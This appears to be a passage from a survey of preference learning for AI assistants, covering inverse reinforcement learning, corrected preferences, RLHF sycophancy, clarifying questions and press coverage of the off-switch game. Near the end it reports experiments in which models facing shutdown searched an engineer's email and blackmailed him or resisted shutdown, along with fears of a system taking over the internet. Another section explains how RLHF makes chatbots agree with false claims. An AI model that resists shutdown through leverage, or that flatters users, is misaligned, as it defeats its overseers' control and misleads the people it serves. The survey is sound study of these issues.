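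In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out which errors a robot can make about people and still reach the right conclusion, given unlimited data. If the robot assumes that people never err, that assumption must be exactly right. If it uses the noisily rational model instead, it can have the wrong noise level and still rank all policies correctly. Even when people's choices don't fit that model, the robot will find the best policy as long as they take every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, but takes coffee 50% of the time, water 30% and tea 20%. The robot wrongly concludes that she prefers water to tea, but it still brings her coffee. It would fail with a smoker who would rather not smoke, because her most frequent choice is not her best one.

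None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about where actions lead. Suppose a robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the person's is 0.5. She takes 10 now instead of 15 at the next step, because the 15 is worth only 7.5 to her now. The robot infers that the later reward must be less than about 11. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Their test is strict because it requires exactly the right best policies. It can become easier to pass if designers know that only a few things could matter to the person. For example, if only a single event carries reward, the discount factor makes no difference. That may help explain why the tests by Hong and colleagues, each with one unknown number, went well.

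Someone's behaviour may also not reveal how they think the world works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible for an AI system in a new situation when an observer is unsure of the system's picture of the world.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how wrong an inferred reward function is, not just whether it is wrong. They object to the squared difference that Hong and colleagues used. If coffee is worth 0.01 more than tea to someone, and the robot infers that it is worth 0.01 less, the difference is tiny but the robot always brings the wrong drink. If the robot infers double the true values, the difference may be large but does no harm. Their own measure is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They conclude that,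 by this measure, a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward function.

The disagreement is partly about what a designer needs. Hong and colleagues give reason to expect that better models of people will usually help, while Skalse and Abate show how little anyone can guarantee. A robot that overrides people needs something closer to a guarantee. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their limit when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

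### What designers have to supply

The car that overrode its passenger could treat her order for speed as a mistake only because its designers had given it her error rate. A passenger who prefers speed and gives the wrong order on 80% of trips would order speed and comfort exactly as often as one who prefers comfort and gives the wrong order on 20%. If the car had treated both error rates as equally likely, the odds between the two preferences would have stayed even no matter how many orders she gave.

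Any robot that treats some choices as mistakes needs similar help:

| What designers must supply | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Some reason to think that her actions or statements favour what she wants | The robot can't tell a preference from its opposite |
| Limits on what she might want, and on how far her wants change between situations | Anything she does can count as what she wanted |
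| An account of how her mistakes arise, or situations in which she is known to choose well | When her choices conflict, the robot can't tell which one is the mistake |
| What she knows, which options she has and how much she values the future | The robot misreads her choices even when they are not mistakes |

Designers can test some of these assumptions by giving people tasks with known goals, as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander. The smoker's case is harder because nobody else can set her goal. The robot's designers have to decide whether her smoking at noon or her regret at night is better evidence of what she wants, and they can't settle that just by recording both.

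## Whether corrected preferences are the right target

A robot that overrides an order assumes that the person has a settled preference that the order fails to express. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal that preference. Economists and philosophers also disagree about whether such a preference always exists, and whether a machine should act on it if it does.

### A request for a cigarette

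Suppose a woman tells her robot at breakfast that she is giving up smoking, and that it should refuse if she asks for a cigarette. After lunch she asks for one. Her two requests have several possible explanations:

| What may have happened | What would serve her preferences |
|---|---|
| A craving has got the better of her | Refusing |
| She has changed her mind since breakfast | Fetching the cigarette |
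| She never wanted to quit and only said so to please her doctor | Fetching the cigarette |
| She wants to quit when she is calm and to smoke after lunch, and nothing ranks one wish above the other | Unclear |

A robot using the model of impatience from Evans and colleagues would lean towards craving as the explanation, because that model treats choices made in advance as less distorted. More evidence might help the robot choose among the first three explanations. If the last explanation is right, the person has no settled preference for the robot to find.

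### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour shows she prefers, and a stated preference is what she says she prefers. An informed preference is what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, treats revealed and informed preferences as different possible goals for an AI system.

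The smoker smokes every day, so her revealed preference is for cigarettes. Her stated preferences contradict each other. Her informed preference depends on how she would weigh the pleasure of smoking against the risk if she were better informed, and some people who know the risks well still smoke. An assistance-game robot starts from behaviour, including speech. When it discounts some of that behaviour as mistaken, it aims at something closer to an informed preference.

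A machine can observe revealed preferences in people's behaviour and respond as it happens, and welfare economists have studied this approach for decades. But behaviour gives reliable information only about choices that people face, and Gabriel sees no clear reason why it should have authority over what a machine does. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be misinformed, harmful, or adapted to poor circumstances. Informed preferences are therefore attractive, provided that people have them.

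### Is there a rational person inside?

Many behavioural economists want to judge policies by what people prefer, even though people depart from the standard model of rational choice. They therefore try to work out what a person would have chosen without lapses of attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method imagines a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain the shell's errors, but they don't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

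Their evidence includes an experiment on coffee mugs. Students asked to choose between a mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug and were asked their selling price valued it at $7.12. Having just been given a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so at least one of these valuations seems wrong. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

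They then imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. If Joe had perfect knowledge, intelligence and self-control but was otherwise unchanged, he would know exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much healthier the fruit would be. But if his values don't settle how to trade pleasure against health, he may still take whichever is at the front, without making any error in reasoning. In that case, he has no true preference between cake and fruit for a cafeteria manager to serve.

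The same objection applies to robots that separate a reward function from a planner. The reward function corresponds to the inner agent, and the planner, which contains the biases, to the shell. The robot would always produce some answer for Joe, because a reward function has to assign one number to cake and another to fruit.

Infante and colleagues accept that people sometimes make mistakes. If energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks an expensive tariff has probably made one. They also allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having two conflicting systems in the mind. The smoker is therefore one of the harder cases for their objection, which is stronger against a robot that "corrects" her taste in food or how she spends her evenings.

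They also suggest a more modest use of the same methods. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only inconsistent survey answers about what the patient wants. She can tidy them into a consistent model to reach a decision, without claiming that the model was ever in the patient's mind. Robot designers could treat a reward function the same way. But they could then no longer justify a robot overriding someone by saying that it was doing what that person really wanted.

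Defenders of corrected preferences have replied that such preferences need no inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that one can define them by structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This removes the imaginary reasoner, but Joe's attitudes could become consistent with either cake or fruit ranked first. In *On the Econ within*, a reply to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Infante and his co-authors acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

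### Correcting choices without hidden preferences

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) offer a way to correct some choices without assuming that anyone has hidden preferences. They count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If she sometimes chooses each, the comparison stays undecided. This test does not rank cake above fruit for Joe, and an economist has to accept that.

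They then allow one kind of correction, in which a choice can be set aside if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look left before stepping into the road. Nobody concludes that they wanted to step in front of a car, since they hadn't noticed where the traffic was coming from. The choices they make when they are paying attention to the traffic are a better guide to what they want.

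Bernheim and Rangel had earlier used neuroscience to argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to predict rewards when cues linked to the drug are present. Choices made around those cues therefore rest on faulty information, and commitments made away from them deserve more weight. This argument gives the robot a reason to follow what the smoker said at breakfast if she asks for a cigarette because a neighbour has just lit one, but not if she asks after an hour's calm thought.

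Bernheim and Rangel reject the argument that her breakfast request should take priority because it was a decision about how to treat her later requests. She made that decision at a distance from the cigarette, and the dispute is over whether choices made at a distance are better than choices made in the moment. Asking her which of the two should count would produce a third choice, which raises the same question.

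Their standard would rule out much of the second-guessing that robots in this field do. The car that overrode its passenger had received five orders for comfort and one for speed. Those orders conflict, so her choices alone don't settle which she prefers. The car would need evidence that she had misspoken or misunderstood her situation, and an error rate supplied by its designers is not evidence about this particular order.

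### Deciding for oneself

Calling a choice a mistake makes it easier to justify interfering with it. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent doesn't pretend the child is mistaken about wanting it, so she is openly replacing the child's judgement with her own. A robot that says a cigarette goes against the smoker's real preference may also be replacing the smoker's judgement with its own, but less openly.

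Even a robot that is right about what is good for the smoker may wrong her by taking the decision away. Hausman and Welch, whose argument Infante and colleagues discuss, define autonomy as the control people have over their own evaluations and choices. They object to policies that exploit people's psychological weaknesses, even for their own benefit, and contrast them with rational persuasion. A robot that reminds the smoker of what she said at breakfast is persuading her, whereas one that hides the lighter and pretends not to know where it is has bypassed her judgement.

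Supporters of assistance games can reply that people also have preferences about who decides. Infante and colleagues suggest that people who know their choices are inconsistent may still want others to respect those choices. A robot can include this preference in the reward function. If it estimates that a cigarette is worth −5 to the smoker and that being overruled on something she considers her own business is worth −8, it should fetch the cigarette.

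This makes autonomy one consideration among many. If the robot instead puts the cigarette's harm at −20, it refuses, however much she resents it. It also has to estimate how much she values deciding for herself, and it may get that wrong too. Designers could put deference above everything else, as Nayebi proposes, but both of her requests are orders, so deference alone doesn't determine which one the robot should follow.

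A robot that never refused anything could not help someone who wants to be refused. People who ask a friend to keep their cigarettes are using the friend's refusal to control their own behaviour. As a compromise, a smoker could set the terms at breakfast, for instance by telling the robot to make her wait half an hour for a cigarette and then do as she says. That gives a craving time to pass and still lets her change her mind. It works only if the robot knows at breakfast that she means what she says.

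Thoma (2020) asks whether economists can still avoid paternalism once they accept that people's choices are inconsistent, and calls the critique of corrected preferences powerful. Robot designers face a further difficulty because doing nothing is also a decision. If only the robot can open the cupboard where the cigarettes are, it must either help the person smoke or stop them.

### Preferences that change

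In an assistance game, the human's reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). One of the paper's examples is close to the smoker's case. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to disregard that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, leaving her content in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

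Their simplest example has numbers. A recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates each exposure at −100. After the first he becomes a believer and rates each further exposure at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone is worth 0 and that the system has ten chances to show him something:

| Whose judgement counts | Score for ten exposures | What the system does |
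|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Converts him |

Judging by Bob's starting preferences can trap people, though it looks safest here. If Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him believing them, and if he drifted away from them by himself, it would try to bring him back. The smoker's robot would likewise hold her, for the rest of her life, to what she said at breakfast.

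Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. With only two exposures, converting Bob scores −100 + 100 = 0, so the system gains nothing by it. But a short-sighted system has other bad incentives. It will show people clickbait because they click on it today, and its plans don't extend to tomorrow, when they will trust its recommendations less.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose judgement counts and found faults in all of them. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person that could come about would judge itself at least as well off as it would be without the system. That rules out converting Bob, but it can also rule out nearly everything else, since people's earlier and later selves often disagree. They conclude that there may be no correct answer to which preferences a system should serve, though they are somewhat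 reassured that people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

If preferences changed only because people learned what they liked, a robot could aim to satisfy the preferences they would eventually reach. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* takes that approach. But people whose preferences changed for other reasons may also say that they learned something. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences form partly through interacting with the machine, so satisfying them can't be the only test of a system. A system that respects people and one that wins their agreement by shaping what they want could both satisfy them fully. The paper adds that a person's preferences differ in how abstract and how long-term they are, and that nobody has shown which kind should prevail when they conflict.

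### Whose preferences?

Most robots affect more than one person. In *Human Compatible*, Russell builds on the economist John Harsanyi's proof that, under certain conditions, including that everyone has the same beliefs, someone who acts for a group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Russell favours giving everyone's preferences equal weight.

The sum causes trouble when people care about each other's fortunes. Russell writes a person's utility as her own well-being plus some multiple of someone else's. For two people, Alice and Bob, that is

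Alice's utility = Alice's well-being + c × Bob's well-being

Alice is kind to Bob if c, the weight she gives his well-being, is positive, and malicious if it is negative. Suppose that c is −2 and that Bob cares only about himself. Their utilities then add up to Alice's well-being minus Bob's, so a robot that maximises the sum has a reason to make Bob worse off. Harsanyi proposed leaving malicious preferences out of the sum, and Russell cautiously agrees.

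Envy is harder to leave out. An envious Alice minds how far ahead of her Bob is:

Alice's utility = Alice's well-being − e × (Bob's well-being − Alice's well-being)

With e = 2, this equals three times her own well-being minus twice Bob's. Bob's well-being has the same weight of −2 as in the malice example, so the robot again gains by harming him. Pride in being ahead of others works the same way. Russell notes that envy and pride are far more common than malice, and he largely leaves open what a machine should do about them.

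Leaving out malice also differs in kind from correcting for slips and biases. Even after careful thought and with all the facts, Alice may want Bob to suffer. The robot would be ignoring her preference because it is wrong to act on it, and that moral standard can't come from her preferences.

Adding up preferences requires comparing them between people. Doubling all of one person's values doesn't change what a robot does if it serves only her, but it can if the robot also serves someone else. People also have a reason to exaggerate. If one neighbour values quiet at 3 and another values playing music at 2, a robot that adds up their true values keeps the music off. The second neighbour can get the music turned on by claiming a value of 10.

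Giving everyone's interests equal weight also conflicts with what people ordinarily expect of a personal assistant. Russell imagines a household robot that tells its owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. Few people would buy such a robot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks whether developers should design an assistant to consider only its user's interests or other people's as well.

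### Roles in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment. People form preferences from reasons and values, which don't always reduce to a single scale, and a preference isn't acceptable just because someone has it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the standards of a good assistant, much as people expect doctors to meet the standards of their profession.

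Judging each system by the standards of its role deals more directly with some of the problems of adding up preferences. A household robot may put its owner first because that is part of its job, within limits that protect everyone else. It refuses to help Alice hurt Bob because assistants must not do that, without working out how much she would enjoy it. Society would have many systems with different roles instead of one that tries to satisfy humanity as a whole.

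Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. They also think systems should sometimes follow informed preferences. They set out a research agenda and do not claim to prove their case.

A robot's role only sometimes determines whether it should give her the cigarette. A shop's robot would sell it to her, and a robot at a clinic for people who want to quit would refuse. A household assistant has no such settled role, and people disagree about whether a good one would hold her to her word. Those who write its norms could decide that it should remind her once and then comply, or refuse for as long as she had asked. Under either rule, the robot would still have to judge whether she meant what she said at breakfast.

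## Assistants built on language models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have to work out what people want from loosely worded requests, but developers don't usually train them by solving an assistance game. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to predict text. Developers typically train the model to imitate examples of good answers, then improve it using people's judgements of its answers, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

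### Learning from pairs of answers

In RLHF, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores explain the raters' choices. The usual formula is

P(rater picks A over B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

This is the noisily rational formula with two options and a noise level of 1. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) notes both names. Fixing the noise level does no harm if only the ranking of answers matters. If 88% of raters pick A, the reward model scores it 2 points above B, the same gap as between coffee and tea in the earlier example. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for writing too differently from how it wrote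 before.

A robot in an assistance game keeps several candidate reward functions and a probability for each, whereas a standard reward model keeps only the one that fits best, which leaves the chatbot with no measure of uncertainty about what the user wants. Suppose half the people who ask for a shorter letter want a light trim, and half want a single paragraph. Each version wins half its comparisons, so the two get equal scores, as they would if everyone were happy with either. The chatbot therefore can't tell from the scores that it should ask which one this user wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add in *AssistanceZero* that rating single answers discourages clarifying questions, because the benefit of a question appears only in a later answer.

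The reward model also can't distinguish raters' mistakes from their preferences. If raters make random mistakes, the gap in scores between better and worse answers shrinks, but the better answers still score higher. If raters share a bias, such as trusting a confident tone, the reward model learns to score confident-sounding answers higher.

### How flattery becomes a reward

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from raters' choices to the chatbot's behaviour.

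Suppose that before RLHF, a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters who compare the two kinds of answer pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. The reward model therefore scores agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k × score) and rescales, where k measures how hard it pushes towards high scores. The odds of agreeing are thus multiplied by 1.5 to the power of k:

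| Training pressure k | Chatbot agrees with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

In the example, only a modest majority of raters prefer agreement, but the trained chatbot agrees almost every time. The example gives all agreeing answers one score and all correcting answers another. If scores vary within each group, agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections but loses 99% of the time to the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average lead in score is slightly negative (−0.09) because its large deficit against the tenth correction outweighs its small leads over the other nine. Gentle training would then make the chatbot agree less.

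Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They used factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers led to more agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and to more correction on the rest.

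Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for a separate bias, which comes from shifts in the rater's state and could enter the reward model in the same way.

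One remedy is to subtract points from an answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the chatbot at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty prevents any increase in flattery while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible, but they didn't test it. The penalty requires a program that reliably recognises agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at their views. It also wouldn't reduce the original 30%.

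### Raters who want different things

The people who wanted a trim differed from those who wanted a paragraph in a way that wasn't recorded in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from that input "hidden context". It can be the rater's identity, her mood, or the instructions she received.

The main example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Its customers say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of them have high incomes and find other content 1 point more useful, while the remaining 20% find the grant information 20 points more useful. On average, the grant information is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points more. But if each customer always picks what suits her, the grant information loses 80% of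 comparisons, and the reward model scores it 1.4 points lower. The chatbot learns to leave it out because these comparisons record only which answer each customer prefers, not how much she prefers it.

When there are more than two answers and raters compare every pair equally often, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Like other voting rules, this one rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose that six raters in ten prefer A to B to C, and the other four prefer B to A to C:

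| | A's average share of wins | B's average share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% |
| The four falsely rank A last | 60% | 70% |

By pretending to prefer C to A, the minority gets its own favourite to the top.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tried this on data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The ranges revealed where those two aims conflicted, though nobody had told the model that there were two. Giving extra weight to the lower scores made the reward model much less likely to favour answers that users had obtained by tricking a chatbot out of its safety rules. Using a range restores some of the doubt that a single score removes, and weighting the lower scores is a form of caution similar to that of the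 robot that kept off the lava. But a wide range shows only that raters disagreed, not whether they had different values or some of them were mistaken.

### An assistance game in Minecraft

In an assistance game, the assistant would be uncertain about the person's goal from the start, but earlier versions had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their game, a player builds a house in the video game Minecraft with help from an assistant that can't see the plan. The house occupies a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine types of block. Both partners earn 1 point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose 1 point for a mistake.

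The first attempt used a standard reinforcement learning method, which learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned mainly that building loses points. It also had to learn from the same noisy score both what the player wanted and how to help.

AssistanceZero separates predicting what the player wants from deciding how to help. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate many possible sequences of moves before it acts, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158, while the pair completed more of the house.

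The assistant also needs a model of the player to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using recordings of five people. For three of the models, the table shows how much of a house each built alone in five minutes.

| Model of the player | Share of the house built |
|---|---|
| Maximises reward, with some random error | 96% |
| Imitates recorded players | 17% |
| Imitates recorded players and plans ahead | 44% |
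| Real players | 42% |

The first model, which approximates noisy rationality, was far too fast and predicted poorly what people did next. The models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants, and the models that only maximised reward produced the worst.

In a trial, sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper, and with an expert human, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants liked that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it would remove others.

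These results don't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the study didn't include a full RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters would struggle to judge a single step, such as moving left instead of up. The imitating assistant practised on simulated games, then learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper. The experimenters also chose the goal, as in the trials with robot arms, and showed it to each participant as a blueprint of the house.

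Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a chatbot could learn the same way, though they haven't built the system. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then be rewarded later in the conversation for asking a clarifying question. An assistant that merely convinced the user it had succeeded would gain less, because the judge would be given the real task.

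### When a question is worth asking

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues apply the idea to language models without further training. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better the assistant would do after hearing them. The assistant asks only if

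expected value of acting after the answer − cost of asking and answering > expected value of acting now

Suppose a user asks for a table at "the Italian place", and the assistant estimates a 60% chance that she means the one near her office. The right booking is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the inconvenience of a question subtracts 0.1. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6 and asking first has a value of 0.9, so the assistant asks. If she can correct a wrong booking, and doing so also subtracts 0.1, then booking at once is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant books. If the restaurant charges for cancellations, asking first may be better again.

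A common alternative is to ask the question that would most reduce uncertainty about the user's preferences. This can waste the user's time. For example, learning which plates a user likes may remove a lot of uncertainty without improving her breakfast.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a text-based kitchen simulation, where an assistant might have to make an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users who appeared in those examples and 56% for new ones. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

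Another test used ambiguous factual questions. Ordinary reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, asked for less clarification when given more reasoning effort. They seemed to use the extra effort to improve the answer to their first interpretation of the question. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification in total.

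Language models played the users in both tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulation for the factual questions against human judges, who agreed in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer. But real users may ignore a question, answer a different one, or not know what they want until they see it. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and even at its best in the kitchen test it left about four in ten preferences unsatisfied.

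### How rational language models take people to be

REVOIR relies on a language model's assumptions about how people behave, and so would the chatbot training that Laidlaw and colleagues propose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions on 9,831 choices between gambles. A typical gamble might offer a 95% chance of winning $26 and a 5% chance of losing $1. The models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, and the researchers could compare these predictions with real participants' choices.

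A person who maximises her average winnings always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict which gambles people would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. The other models showed the same pattern, and it was stronger in the more capable ones. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to the human participants' choices.

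Liu and colleagues also asked the models to work backwards from choices to preferences. Someone who takes a sweet over two others probably likes it more than someone who takes it over only one other. The models ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, because people also interpret each other's choices as if they were rational. A rater may therefore find a chatbot's interpretation of someone natural even when it is wrong. A system with this picture of people would assume too low a β in the noisily rational formula and read too much into a careless choice.

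Liu and colleagues used models from 2024. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found a similar tendency in business experiments, where models simulating the participants came closer to the best decisions than the participants had. It also used older models, such as GPT-4. Newer studies mostly examine the choices models make themselves. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. This finding doesn't settle whether such models still overestimate people's rationality, since a model could choose rationally and also predict human errors well.

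### What developers' rules say about intent

Developers also publish rules for how their assistants should interpret requests. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to weigh the trouble of asking a question against the risk of a wrong guess. REVOIR makes roughly this calculation explicit. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them.

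Both documents let the assistant voice a concern but leave decisions about the user's own affairs to the user. Of the four responses to an order, they favour asking when a request is unclear and warning when it seems unwise, and they reserve refusal mainly for serious harm. The Model Spec relies more on an explicit ranking of whose instructions take priority, while Anthropic's constitution relies more on the model's judgement. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider users' long-term wellbeing, and their reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection. This standard resembles informed preference and carries the same risk of paternalism.

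These rules state what the developers want, which may differ from what training produces. For example, both documents tell the assistant not to flatter people, but a reward model built from ordinary comparisons can still score flattery higher.

### Imitation and human aims

Russell objects to an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate human writing. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports the argument he made at a conference in India. Until about 2020, he said, researchers tried to build machines that choose actions likely to achieve their goals. They then began training systems to imitate people, which produced "imitation humans". The people who wrote the training text want to be rich, stay alive, find a spouse and gain power, and Russell expects systems that imitate them to acquire the same goals.

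This would break his first principle, under which a machine has no interests of its own. A robot that infers someone's preferences doesn't adopt them, because its designers have fixed its objective separately. Imitation lacks this separation because the model learns to produce what a person would produce.

As evidence, Russell cites experiments in which systems believed that an engineer might switch them off. Some searched his email, found evidence of misconduct and blackmailed him. Russell fears that a future system could take over the internet to protect itself. He says that shutting down the internet to regain control could cost tens of trillions of dollars, and that thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed.

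One reply is that a model can predict what people with a certain aim would write without having that aim itself. The same model can continue a miser's diary or a monk's, and the prompt and later training influence which character it plays. Human writing also includes people's scruples, such as their reasons for not blackmailing anyone, so imitation should pass those on too. Neither point guarantees that a model will play a harmless character.

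Similar behaviour can also have different causes in people and machines. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models choices between standard and premium products. Describing a purchase as a treat, for instance, made the models choose the premium product more often, as it does with people. The theory of human choice they used predicts that such descriptions also make buyers care less about price and more about quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. This weakens the inference from human-like behaviour to human motives, although the study covered shopping, not survival, and a machine that resists shutdown is dangerous whatever its motive.

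Russell's older argument that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead offers another explanation for the resistance. A model trained to finish tasks may avoid shutdown only because shutdown would leave the task unfinished. The shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well, since GPT-5 stopped resisting when told to comply, which would be surprising if it had a strong instinct to survive. But a model that imitates people might also obey a clear instruction, as people often do. Comparing the same model before and after it is trained to complete tasks would be more informative. If imitation is the cause, the resistance should be present before that training.

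## How the press and popular books have told the story

The public has learned about inverse reinforcement learning mostly from journalists and from Russell's talks and books. In June 2017, New Scientist reported that robots would be more useful if they lacked confidence. Other outlets picked up the story, and several wrote about the robots as if they had feelings. BGR's *Messing with robots’ self-confidence could prevent the AI apocalypse* (2017) described robots with "built-in anxiety", and Gizmodo Australia imagined AI as a "spineless weenie that longs for our approval". TechRadar published Geere's *Self-doubting robots could integrate more easily into society*. Templeton's *Like Humans, Insecure Robots Are Easier to Control*, in Inverse, described "robot puppies" that seek their masters' approval.

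All these stories were about *The Off-Switch Game*, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a single decision with two idealised players. The paper involves no physical robot and no robot emotions. The journalists used "confidence" to describe how narrow a range the robot puts on an action's likely worth to a person. The paper mentions anxiety only when quoting a 1951 radio talk, in which Alan Turing said the danger of machines more intelligent than people "can give us anxiety".

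### Robots that lack confidence

The term "self-doubt" suggests that the robot doubts its own abilities. ZME Science described the research as a study of a robot's sense of "its own usefulness", perhaps because the paper often uses the word "utility", which there means how good an outcome is for the human. A car can be certain that it drives better than its passenger and still not know whether she wants to stop for lunch. It has a reason to ask her only because it is unsure what she wants.

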